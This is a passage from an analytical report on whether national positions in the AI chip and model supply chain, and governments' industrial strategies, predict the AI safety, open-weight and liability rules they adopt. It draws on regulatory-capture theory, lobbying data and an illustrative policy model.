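# Whether national industrial strategy predicts the safety provisions governments adopt for AI

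## The AI supply chain, industrial strategy and the rules to be explained

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) differently. The European Union's AI Act is a comprehensive statute that places legal duties on companies that build general-purpose models. Japan also has an AI statute, but the government cannot fine companies under it. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out these differences for eight jurisdictions. Governments also disagree about whether companies should release models for anyone to download, and about who must pay when an AI system hurts someone.

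A few countries make AI chips, a few build AI models, and most buy what the others produce. One explanation for a government's AI rules, the industrial explanation, is that they depend largely on the country's place in this trade and on what the government does to improve that place.

If industrial strategy explains which safety provisions governments adopt, an analyst could forecast a government's safety policy from trade statistics and subsidy budgets, possibly years before a legislature drafts a bill. In that case, if a government refuses to require safety testing because it would slow down its model companies, more evidence of danger probably won't change its position much, and diplomats would do better to offer chips, market access or money. If the explanation is wrong, those offers would achieve little, and persuading regulators or the public might work better.

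### From chip design to daily use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a company computes from text, images and other data. The computation needs thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, and no country makes these alone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces a chip from its specification to the data centre, but cautions that the industry is more a network of suppliers than a single line.

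The supply chain for AI chips starts with design, most of which is done by large American companies. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leader, with AMD and Broadcom among the others. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

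Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. It also does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working unit, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the whole supply chain. Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since begun production in the United States, so the share may now be lower.

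AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three firms make all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Chip factories depend in turn on machines and materials from elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu finds that five firms sell about 70 per cent of the equipment for processing silicon wafers, and that five firms sell about 90 per cent of the wafers. The big equipment firms include Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the big wafer firms include Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco. China is strong in raw materials and produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chip makers need in small amounts and cannot easily get elsewhere.

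Akimitsu compares these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Extreme-ultraviolet scanners score about 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and use of the leading models about 1,150.

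Models look competitive here because the index counts firms. Akimitsu's score based on developers' countries rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models from part of the year. The country-based score is the relevant one for a question about governments, because ministers care whether the industry is at home, and a market with a dozen rival firms can still be almost entirely foreign.

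Finished chips go into data centres, where companies train models and then run them for customers. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, followed by Germany (529), the United Kingdom (523) and China (449). These counts ignore important differences in size. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier count of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at about three quarters, with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan marginal. Customers can rent computing from abroad, so a cluster's users may be in a different country.

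Whether the United States or China builds more models depends on the list. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean, with one each from France and the United Kingdom. Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese and 68 American in a sample of 164 frontier models from the same year. Both use Epoch AI's data, and in both counts the two countries together produced more than four fifths of the total. The best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

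Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates of how many months each country's best model trails the frontier. Only seven countries have a model good enough to be included, and Japan and Taiwan are not among them.

The last step in the supply chain is use, and the countries with the highest rates of use are often not the ones that build AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The United States ranks 21st, at 31.3 per cent. The estimate is probably weakest in China, where people mostly use domestic apps, because Microsoft works from its own product data, corrected for device shares and internet access.

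### Where the seven jurisdictions stand

A country's industrial position is its place in this chain. A country is a chip maker if it earns substantial income from designing or making AI chips, their memory, or the equipment and materials for them. It is a model developer if its firms build models at or near the frontier of capability, and an adopter if it mainly uses models from abroad, however much AI it uses. The table combines Stanford HAI's model counts with Microsoft's two sets of estimates.

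| Jurisdiction | Role in chips | Notable models, 2025 | Months behind the frontier, early 2026 | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips; makes memory and equipment | 50 | 0 | 31.3% | Chip maker and model developer |
| China | Huawei chips, mainly for the home market; gallium | 30 | 5.3 | Outside the top 25 countries | Model developer; chip maker on a smaller scale |
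| South Korea | Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory | 5 | 5.9 | 37.1% | Chip maker and model developer |
| Taiwan | Fabricates nearly all leading AI chips | Not listed | Not listed | 31.8% | Chip maker and adopter |
| Japan | Equipment and silicon wafers | Not listed | Not listed | Ranks 48th | Chip maker and adopter |
| European Union | Only maker of extreme-ultraviolet scanners | 1 (France) | 7.0 (France) | France 47.8%, Germany 31.1% | Chip maker and adopter; France also a developer |
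| United Kingdom | Small | 1 | 7.7 | 42.2% | Adopter with strong research |

Almost every row is a mixture of industrial interests, which complicates the industrial explanation. South Korea is the clearest example, because its companies would not all benefit from the same rules. SK Hynix and Samsung gain when AI chip purchases rise anywhere in the world, while Naver, Kakao and LG build Korean models that compete with American ones at home. A rule that burdens foreign model companies might help Naver but do nothing for SK Hynix, or even hurt it slightly.

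The European Union has the same difficulty spread over 27 member states. The Netherlands has ASML, France has the model company Mistral, and most of the others are mainly buyers. Japan, like the Union, sells equipment to the world's chip factories and mostly uses foreign models, but far fewer of its people use AI. Taiwan earns more from AI hardware than almost anyone, yet it has no model near the frontier. It accounts for 12 per cent of world exports of AI-related goods, against China's 18 per cent, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

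Ownership makes the United Kingdom hard to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, but an American company has owned it since 2014. Ian Hogarth, the venture capitalist who chaired the British government's AI safety taskforce, has asked whether there is a case for reversing the sale, according to the introduction to a collection of essays on AI industrial policy by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The United Kingdom would count as a model developer based on where the researchers work, but the table treats it as mostly an adopter because the industrial explanation depends on economic interest, and most of the profits go abroad.

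Even the two largest players depend on others. American chip designers need Asian factories and memory chips, and those factories need foreign machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls this asymmetric interdependence.

### Industrial programmes and export controls

Industrial strategy is deliberate state action to build or protect chosen industries, such as subsidies, public computing, government purchasing and export controls. The AI Now Institute uses a wider definition that includes regulation, and points out that new AI subsidies often come with weak regulation. That is a fair description of what governments do, but this report has to leave safety rules out of its measure of strategy. Otherwise, exempting model companies from safety testing would count as part of a government's strategy, and the strategy would "predict" the exemption by definition.

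In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offers companies grants and tax credits for building chip factories. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. It followed an executive order that told officials to remove barriers to AI development. Public money is a small part of American AI funding. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The Next Web (2026) reported that private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in the same year, a figure that excludes the Chinese state's spending.

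American export controls limit which chips companies may sell abroad, above all to China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments regulate chips because officials can detect them, count them and keep them from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. The controls changed several times in 2025. Officials withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect and tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, which paused the chip's official exports to China. By spring 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

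US policy then moved towards licensing exports of a stronger chip, the H200. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. This condition serves an industrial aim, although officials defend the policy mainly on security grounds. It is also unclear how much the controls restrict China's access to chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

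China has its own export controls. It began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry and public services. China also leads in public computing, with 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, compared with 44 in all of Europe and Central Asia.

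The European Union's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion in public and private money, part of it for very large shared computing facilities. In the United Kingdom, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 made 50 recommendations on computing, data, talent and the government's own use of AI, and ministers accepted all of them. The British government spent $1.6 billion on AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, more than any other government in Europe, while Germany spent $505 million.

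South Korea's government and its large companies plan to install more than 260,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Japan opened a public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, in January 2025 with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It also subsidises Rapidus, which hopes to make leading-edge chips in Japan, and helped to pay for a TSMC factory in Kumamoto. Taiwan's AI Action Plan 2.0 runs from 2023 to 2026 and supports talent, technology and AI businesses. In December 2025 its legislature passed an AI Fundamental Act that provides for industry subsidies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* describes the aim as going beyond Taiwan's "semiconductor advantage" and combining hardware with software.

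Taiwan's programme shows why position in the supply chain and industrial strategy need separate treatment. Taiwan is a chip maker that also wants to build a software industry. If its AI rules follow present income, they should suit TSMC, but if they follow ambition, they should suit software companies that barely exist yet.

### The rules to be explained

The industrial explanation has to account for safety provisions, which are rules or commitments meant to prevent harm from AI. Examples include testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and registration. Some provisions apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in operations and known as a compute threshold.

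Openness refers to how a government treats open-weight models, whose trained parameters are released for anyone to download and run. A government can fund such releases, exempt them from legal duties, ignore them or restrict them. The choice matters commercially because open weights let adopters use a capable model without paying a foreign supplier for access, but they also create a free competitor for companies that sell access to their own models.

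A liability rule determines who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system, and what that person must prove. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the patient might have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult without access to the developer's records. Under a stricter rule, which costs developers more, the patient might only have to show that the software was defective.

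For each kind of rule, it matters whether the rule is binding, meaning a legal duty backed by a penalty or other enforcement, rather than guidance or a voluntary pledge. Whether a country has an AI law does not determine whether its rules are binding. Japan's AI law, for example, has no penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues also point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, even though ignoring it carries no penalty. They therefore compare each government's whole set of instruments and record legal force separately from content. Recording only which governments had passed an AI act would group Japan with the European Union.

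### What "predicts" demands

Three things have to be true before it makes sense to say that industrial strategy predicts these rules.

The explanation must correctly predict, in advance, whether a country's rules will be light or heavy, because it is easy to tell an economic story after the fact. If a country that develops models has light rules, its government can be said to be protecting its companies. If it has heavy rules, its government can be said to be helping large companies that can afford compliance shut out small ones. An explanation that fits both outcomes can't predict which will occur. The mixed positions in the table make this worse, because almost any Korean rule will suit some Korean company.

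The industrial explanation must also account for AI rules better than its rivals do. Under the legal-tradition explanation, AI rules mostly extend a jurisdiction's existing laws, regulators and habits of governing. Under the political explanation, they result from rivalry between states, incidents, public opinion and copying. Many cases fit more than one explanation. The European Union, mainly an adopter of AI, imposes binding duties on model developers, most of which are foreign. This fits the industrial explanation, but it fits the legal-tradition explanation just as well, since the Union had long regulated products and personal data through detailed law. Cases where the explanations predict different rules are more useful for choosing between them. Japan and the European Union have similar positions in the supply chain but very different statutes, which seems to count against any version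 of the industrial explanation that relies on position alone. A defender could reply that Japan's low use of AI gives its government more reason to encourage adoption. That may be right, but the explanation must then include the level of use everywhere, including in Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

Finally, if a country's position in the supply chain shapes its safety rules, the rules should change after the position does, and in the expected direction. For example, a country should start to treat model developers differently after its own firms reach the frontier. If a new government rewrites the rules while the same companies lead the same markets, position cannot be the cause. Industrial strategy might be, but the same politicians often choose the strategy and the safety rules in the same month, so something else, such as their party's view of regulation, could explain both. Evidence from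 position is therefore stronger than evidence from strategy, because position changes slowly and politicians inherit most of it.

With only seven jurisdictions, an explanation whose yes-or-no forecasts were no better than coin tosses would still get at least six right one time in sixteen. The jurisdictions also watch and copy each other, so they provide fewer than seven independent tests. Beating coin tosses is a low standard, because most of the world's governments place no binding duties on model developers. A forecaster who knew nothing about chips and always answered "no binding duty" would usually be right.

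## The case that industrial position shapes AI rules

Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would make companies test large AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Only a few companies train such models, and each can estimate how much staff, computing and time the tests would take. Each also employs people to read bills and talk to legislators. If the government has subsidised these companies or built computing centres with them, it also loses something when they slow down. The tests would benefit millions of people, but each would get only a slightly lower chance of a harm that may never happen, and few of them will read the bill.

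The industrial explanation generalises from this example. A country with many model developers has many organised opponents of such a bill, so it can be expected to adopt lighter duties than a country that buys its models from abroad, where the duties would mostly cost foreign companies money.

### The economic theory of regulation

The argument comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler claimed that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. The state can force people to act or to pay, which no company can do. An industry can use that power by asking for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, and measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products. Butter producers, for example, want less margarine and more bread.

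Stigler thought industries often prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers who would share it. American quotas on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

Voters put up with this because opposing it takes more effort than it is worth. A driver who loses a few dollars a year to the quota would have to study it, along with hundreds of other policies, before voting against the politicians responsible. Those politicians need money and organised support, which industries can supply. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler relied here on the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups of producers organise more easily than large groups of consumers. Stigler called it only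 a plausible conjecture that more concentrated industries can spend more on lobbying.

Stigler also tested the theory on American trucking, using the kind of test one would want for an industrial explanation of AI rules. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, and the railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business. Stigler tried to predict each state's limit from three numbers: the number of farm trucks per farm worker, the average length of a railway haul, and the share of state roads with a good surface. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways with long hauls had less reason to fight them.

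States with more farm trucks, longer hauls and better roads allowed heavier trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where road quality was not statistically significant. Road quality is also ambiguous evidence for the theory, because a state that keeps heavy trucks off weak roads may simply be protecting public property.

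Stigler's second test, on occupational licensing, was less successful. He tried to predict when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, using each occupation's size and concentration in cities. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all with the expected sign, but Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with Stigler's tendency to overclaim. The article is now widely associated with "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

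Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made the theory less absolute. In Peltzman's model, a politician seeks as much support as possible, and loses it from consumers when prices rise and from producers when profits fall. The politician usually settles on a price between the one the industry wants and the one consumers want. This suggests that the government of a country with large AI model companies will write lighter AI rules than it otherwise would, but may still write some.

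Peltzman later added that a safety rule can help the public and still favour large companies, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. US drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which costs a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business.

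### How the argument applies to AI

Stigler compared industries and states within one country. Under the industrial explanation, a country's place in the supply chain also matters, because it determines which companies are there to lobby and how much the government wants them to succeed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses submissions in which OpenAI and Google asked the federal government for relief from state AI rules, or for federal law to override them.

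These sums are tiny next to private investment in American AI, perhaps because lobbying is cheap or because the companies do not expect regulation to cost them much.

Spending totals also don't show what the companies ask for, and POGO notes that some of them favour more oversight. This fits Stigler's 1971 article, which argues that any industry with enough political power tries to control who may enter it. By that logic, the leading AI companies should want licences and expensive tests that start-ups cannot afford. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues similarly that AI companies have reason to describe problems in ways that call for the rules they can most easily satisfy. It adds that fast innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies make capture more likely.

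On its own, Stigler's theory could predict heavy rules in countries with strong model companies. The industrial explanation can predict light rules only if those companies have a reason to give up the protection from new competitors that heavy rules offer. The most likely reason is foreign competition. The US Civil Aeronautics Board did not let any new major airline start up between 1938 and the time of Stigler's article, and foreign airlines could not fly domestic American routes. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models worldwide. A licensing rule might keep out newcomers at home, but a company that pays for testing must still compete abroad with companies that do not.

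The 2026 American elections also showed that industry money does not always win races. Super PACs are committees that can spend without limit on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the congressional races, and White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics even before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. Stigler's argument works best when voters are not paying attention, and by late 2026 many American voters were paying attention. Still, election results are a limited test, since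 companies direct much of their lobbying at people already in office.

Governments have their own stake in the industry. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) uses the term "de-risking state" for a government that builds a profitable market for private companies while carrying most of the risk itself. The British government, for example, committed close to $1.5 billion to computing, and Microsoft pledged nearly twice as much for AI infrastructure in the country. According to von Thun's chapter in the same collection, *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, seven EU member states put €1.2 billion of state aid into cloud computing projects by 19 companies, and only European companies were eligible.

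A minister who has announced projects like these will not want safety rules to delay them. But public money also gives the minister some leverage, because the government can refuse to fund companies that skip safety tests. It is unclear which effect is usually stronger. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which Amazon and Microsoft supported, describes a similar trade-off. A state can monitor a few large companies more easily than many small ones, but the large ones bargain with it on more equal terms and may capture it.

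The people whom safety rules would protect are poorly organised in comparison. Groups that speak for them exist, but policymakers and companies often ignore them, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. Some of those people also have no vote where the rules are made. A model built in California can harm someone in Brazil, so even a government that serves its own voters perfectly will count only part of the harm.

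Industrial position can lead to light rules in two ways, which forecasters should distinguish. Officials may favour home companies because they believe this is good for the country, or because the companies have captured them. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, and companies trying to capture those rules.

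Both routes lead to similar rules where the leading companies are national, as in the United States, but to different rules where they are foreign. In a summary of the same article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator. The largest companies it supervises are American. If foreign companies can capture a regulator too, a country that builds no models may still have light rules, and its place in the supply chain would predict its rules much less well.

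Capture is also hard to identify. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, counts industry influence as capture only when it leads to outcomes against the public interest. Applying this definition requires knowing how strict the rules should have been, which is usually in dispute. The industrial explanation avoids this problem because it only has to predict which rules governments adopt, not whether they are good.

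### Sparing home companies or burdening foreign ones

Writers who treat regulation as a tool of industrial policy say one way a government can help its companies is to leave them alone. Lancieri and colleagues, for example, interpret the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier safety measures, as a decisive move towards the interests of local industry.

A government can also protect its companies by writing rules that mostly burden foreign competitors. Stigler treated the tariff as a form of entry control, and a costly legal requirement can work like a tariff if it falls mainly on imports. Von Thun counts regulation as industrial policy when governments use it to favour national companies, and notes that the European Union openly intends its Digital Markets Act and Data Act to increase Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

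The two versions give opposite forecasts for a country such as France, whose model developer Mistral trails the American leaders. The sparing version implies that France will resist obligations on model developers, as it did with Germany and Italy in the AI Act negotiations. The protectionist version implies that France will support them, since most of the companies that would bear the compliance costs are American.

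Protectionist AI rules can easily backfire if they apply equally to home and foreign companies. Google can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more revenue than Mistral can, so an equal duty hurts Mistral more, just as Dodd-Frank hurt small banks more than large ones. A government can avoid this by setting a compute threshold that foreign leaders' models exceed and its own companies' models do not. The protectionist version of the case therefore predicts thresholds or exemptions that fit home companies, and equal duties for everyone would count against it.

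Exemptions for small companies are weaker evidence because, as Stigler found, politics tends to favour them even where no foreigners are involved. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

Strict rules might also help a country's industry without burdening its competitors. Von Thun argues that strict safety rules can create the public trust that AI needs for mass use, and the European Commission has defended the AI Act on similar grounds. If they are right, a country that adopts AI has an industrial reason for strict rules, and the contrast between safety and industry weakens.

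In June 2023 many European companies, including Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter warning that the EU's AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. None of the four mainly develops frontier models. They are the kind of company that buys AI, so their protest counts against the assumption that adopters will favor regulating their suppliers. Customers may end up paying for the suppliers' compliance, or may lose access to the product.

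### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these forces combine. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Let s be the strictness of a government's safety duties on model developers, where 0 means no duties. The government weighs these quantities:

- a, the harm that the duties prevent at home
- e, the chip earnings that the country loses because the duties reduce demand for chips
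- x, the loss to the country if foreign developers withdraw
- c, the cost of compliance, and d, the share of it that falls on home companies
- k, the cost of administration
- λ (lambda), the extra weight that the government gives to its own industry

The harm prevented and the losses from chips and withdrawal grow in proportion to s. Compliance and administration costs grow with its square, because the first few tests are cheap and each further demand costs more. The government's net benefit is then

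W(s) = (a − λe − x)s − ½(λdc + k)s²

The best choice is where a little more strictness would neither raise nor lower W. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a − λe − x − (λdc + k)s = 0, so s = (a − λe − x) / (λdc + k)

Losses from withdrawal carry no extra weight because they fall on users throughout the economy. The table uses a = 1, c = 1 and k = 0.5, with three values of λ.

| Country | d | e | x | s if λ = 0 | s if λ = 2 | s if λ = 3 |
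|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Chip maker | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Adopter | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Adopter whose suppliers may leave | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

When λ = 0, the government gives its industry no weight, and the first three countries choose the same rules. When λ = 2, their rules differ. The developer chooses light duties because its own companies pay 80 per cent of the cost, while the adopter can be three times as strict because foreigners pay nearly all of it.

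However, if the adopter would lose 0.7 from foreign companies withdrawing, its preferred strictness falls from 1.43 to 0.43, which is below the developer's. This reversal happens when the loss, x, exceeds 0.67. The same industrial position can therefore produce either the strictest rules in the table or almost the lightest, depending on whether foreign companies would leave.

Such threats are sometimes real. Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply or evade, the government enforces the rule or tolerates evasion, and companies may then withdraw. Google and Meta left the Chinese market rather than obey its censorship laws. In Europe, Meta and Apple have postponed or skipped releasing their newest models, citing unclear law. That is a much smaller loss to Europeans than full withdrawal would be.

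An adopter may also fear losing future investment. GIGA expects permissive countries to attract more business but also more misuse, and says flexible rules already draw companies and talent to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. CERRE finds that "middle powers" such as the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore, which face powerful foreign companies, prefer guidance and other soft law, which fits a high value of x.

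Market size should matter as well. A developer gives up far more revenue by leaving the European Union than by leaving Taiwan, so the Union has less reason to believe a threat to leave. This may explain why the Union regulates more strictly than smaller adopters, but it works less well for Japan, whose market is also large.

The chip maker's result is the least reliable. It falls from 0.80 to 0.20 when λ rises from 2 to 3, and ends up below the developer's. The value of e is also doubtful. If Taiwan makes model companies test their products before selling them there, American companies will probably order about as many Taiwanese chips as before. That would put e near 0, and at e = 0 the chip maker would choose 2.00, the strictest rule in the table. Other countries' rules threaten a chip maker's industry more than its own rules do, so its industrial interest may show up mainly in diplomacy.

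The harm a country can prevent, a, also varies. If foreign developers already test their models because another government requires it, an adopter gains little by requiring the same tests. If other countries' rules already prevent two thirds of the harm, a is only one third, and the adopter chooses 0.48, the same level as the developer, even if nobody threatens to leave. Evasion also lowers a, because a rule that companies ignore prevents little harm.

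The model as written mostly follows the version of the argument in which governments spare their own companies. Including protectionism means adding λb to the top of the fraction, where b is what home companies gain when a rule burdens their foreign rivals. With λ = 2, a country whose companies trail the frontier and would pay 30 per cent of the compliance cost chooses 0.91 if b = 0 and 1.45 if b = 0.3. Nobody has measured b for any country, so a forecaster who could choose it after seeing the rules could explain almost anything.

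The model also leaves out much of what governments care about. CERRE lists six aims of AI governance, including industrial policy, fundamental rights and national security, and finds all six in every jurisdiction it compares. A government could still put industrial policy first, but the model only assumes this.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The same reasoning extends to open weights and liability. Open-weight models compete with paid access to closed models, so a country whose companies lead in selling access has reason not to support them. A country whose developers trail has reason to support them, because free models can win users from the leaders. Chip makers also benefit from open-weight models, because the more people run models, the more chips they need. Adopters save money and gain some security, since a foreign company can stop providing a service but cannot take back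 a model that people have already downloaded.

If industrial position shapes liability rules, a developer country would protect its developers by making victims prove carelessness. An adopter country would make claims against developers easy while shielding the local hospitals and businesses that use the models. A chip-making country has little at stake unless the law holds hardware suppliers responsible for what models do. Hardly any government is likely to propose that, so correctly predicting that a chip-making country won't adopt such a rule would prove very little.

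Most of the seven jurisdictions hold more than one industrial position, so the forecaster has to assign each to a row in advance. The United States, China and South Korea belong with the developers, because a domestic rule on models burdens their model companies more than their chip companies. Taiwan is the best test of the chip-maker predictions, because it earns a lot from chips and has no model near the frontier. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom belong with the adopters, although France's interest in Mistral moves the Union slightly towards the developers.

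The forecaster must also estimate the risk of withdrawal before looking at the rules, using evidence such as delayed launches and market size. Correct predictions of strict rules deserve the most credit because such rules are rare.

| Position | Kind of rule | Predicted stance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Safety duties | Voluntary or light duties on its own leading companies | Binding, costly testing or risk duties that its own leading companies must meet |
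| Model developer | Open weights | A leader gives no support and may restrict release; a trailing developer funds or exempts open models | A leader promotes open weights while its main companies sell closed models, or a trailing developer restricts them |
| Model developer | Liability | Victims must prove carelessness, or the law shields developers | Developers must pay without proof of carelessness |
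| Chip maker | Safety duties | Moderate binding duties, but no limits on training or data centres | No binding duties, or limits on computing at home |
| Chip maker | Open weights | Support | Restrictions on releasing weights |
| Chip maker | Liability | No liability for hardware suppliers | Hardware suppliers share liability for harm that models cause |
| Adopter | Safety duties | Strict binding duties if foreign developers would probably stay; guidance if they would probably leave | Only guidance where developers show no sign of leaving, or strict duties that survive after major developers have left |
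| Adopter | Open weights | Support or exemptions | Heavier duties on open models than on comparable closed ones |
| Adopter | Liability | Easy claims against foreign developers, with protection for local users | Local users carry the liability while foreign developers escape it |

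## The case that legal tradition shapes AI rules

When a bank starts using AI to decide who gets a loan, the financial supervisor that licensed the bank can write to it about AI straight away. The supervisor already inspects the bank and can take its licence away, whereas a new AI regulator would need a statute, a budget and staff. The legal-tradition explanation holds that governments mostly respond to AI through existing regulators in this way, and that AI rules therefore differ between countries because their older laws do.

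Political scientists call the general idea neo-institutionalism. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) summarises it as the claim that national policies diverge because of differences in institutions, norms and path dependence. Path dependence means that each choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt. For example, a country with a data-protection authority has trained inspectors, court rulings and company lawyers who know the procedures, and a minister who wanted a very different system for AI could not rely on them.

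Governments often extend existing institutions and laws to AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It identifies 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Prohibitions cluster in areas where criminal law or online-safety law already covered the same conduct. However, a government that wanted to protect its AI companies could also do so through existing regulators, so these findings don't rule out industrial strategy as the explanation.

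### Bradford's three models and their critics

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, divides digital regulation into three models. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and its defenders see government intervention as a threat to growth and liberty. Americans also often argue that governments do not understand technology. The Chinese model is state-driven, because the government uses technology to become richer and to control what citizens communicate. The European model is rights-driven, and its supporters want the government to intervene to protect privacy, dignity, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains from technology. Europeans are more worried that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy.

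ProMarket's 2024 extract from Bradford's book *Digital Empires* calls the models "varieties of digital capitalism", each with its own theory of how markets, the state and rights fit together. On this account, the laws follow from those ideas.

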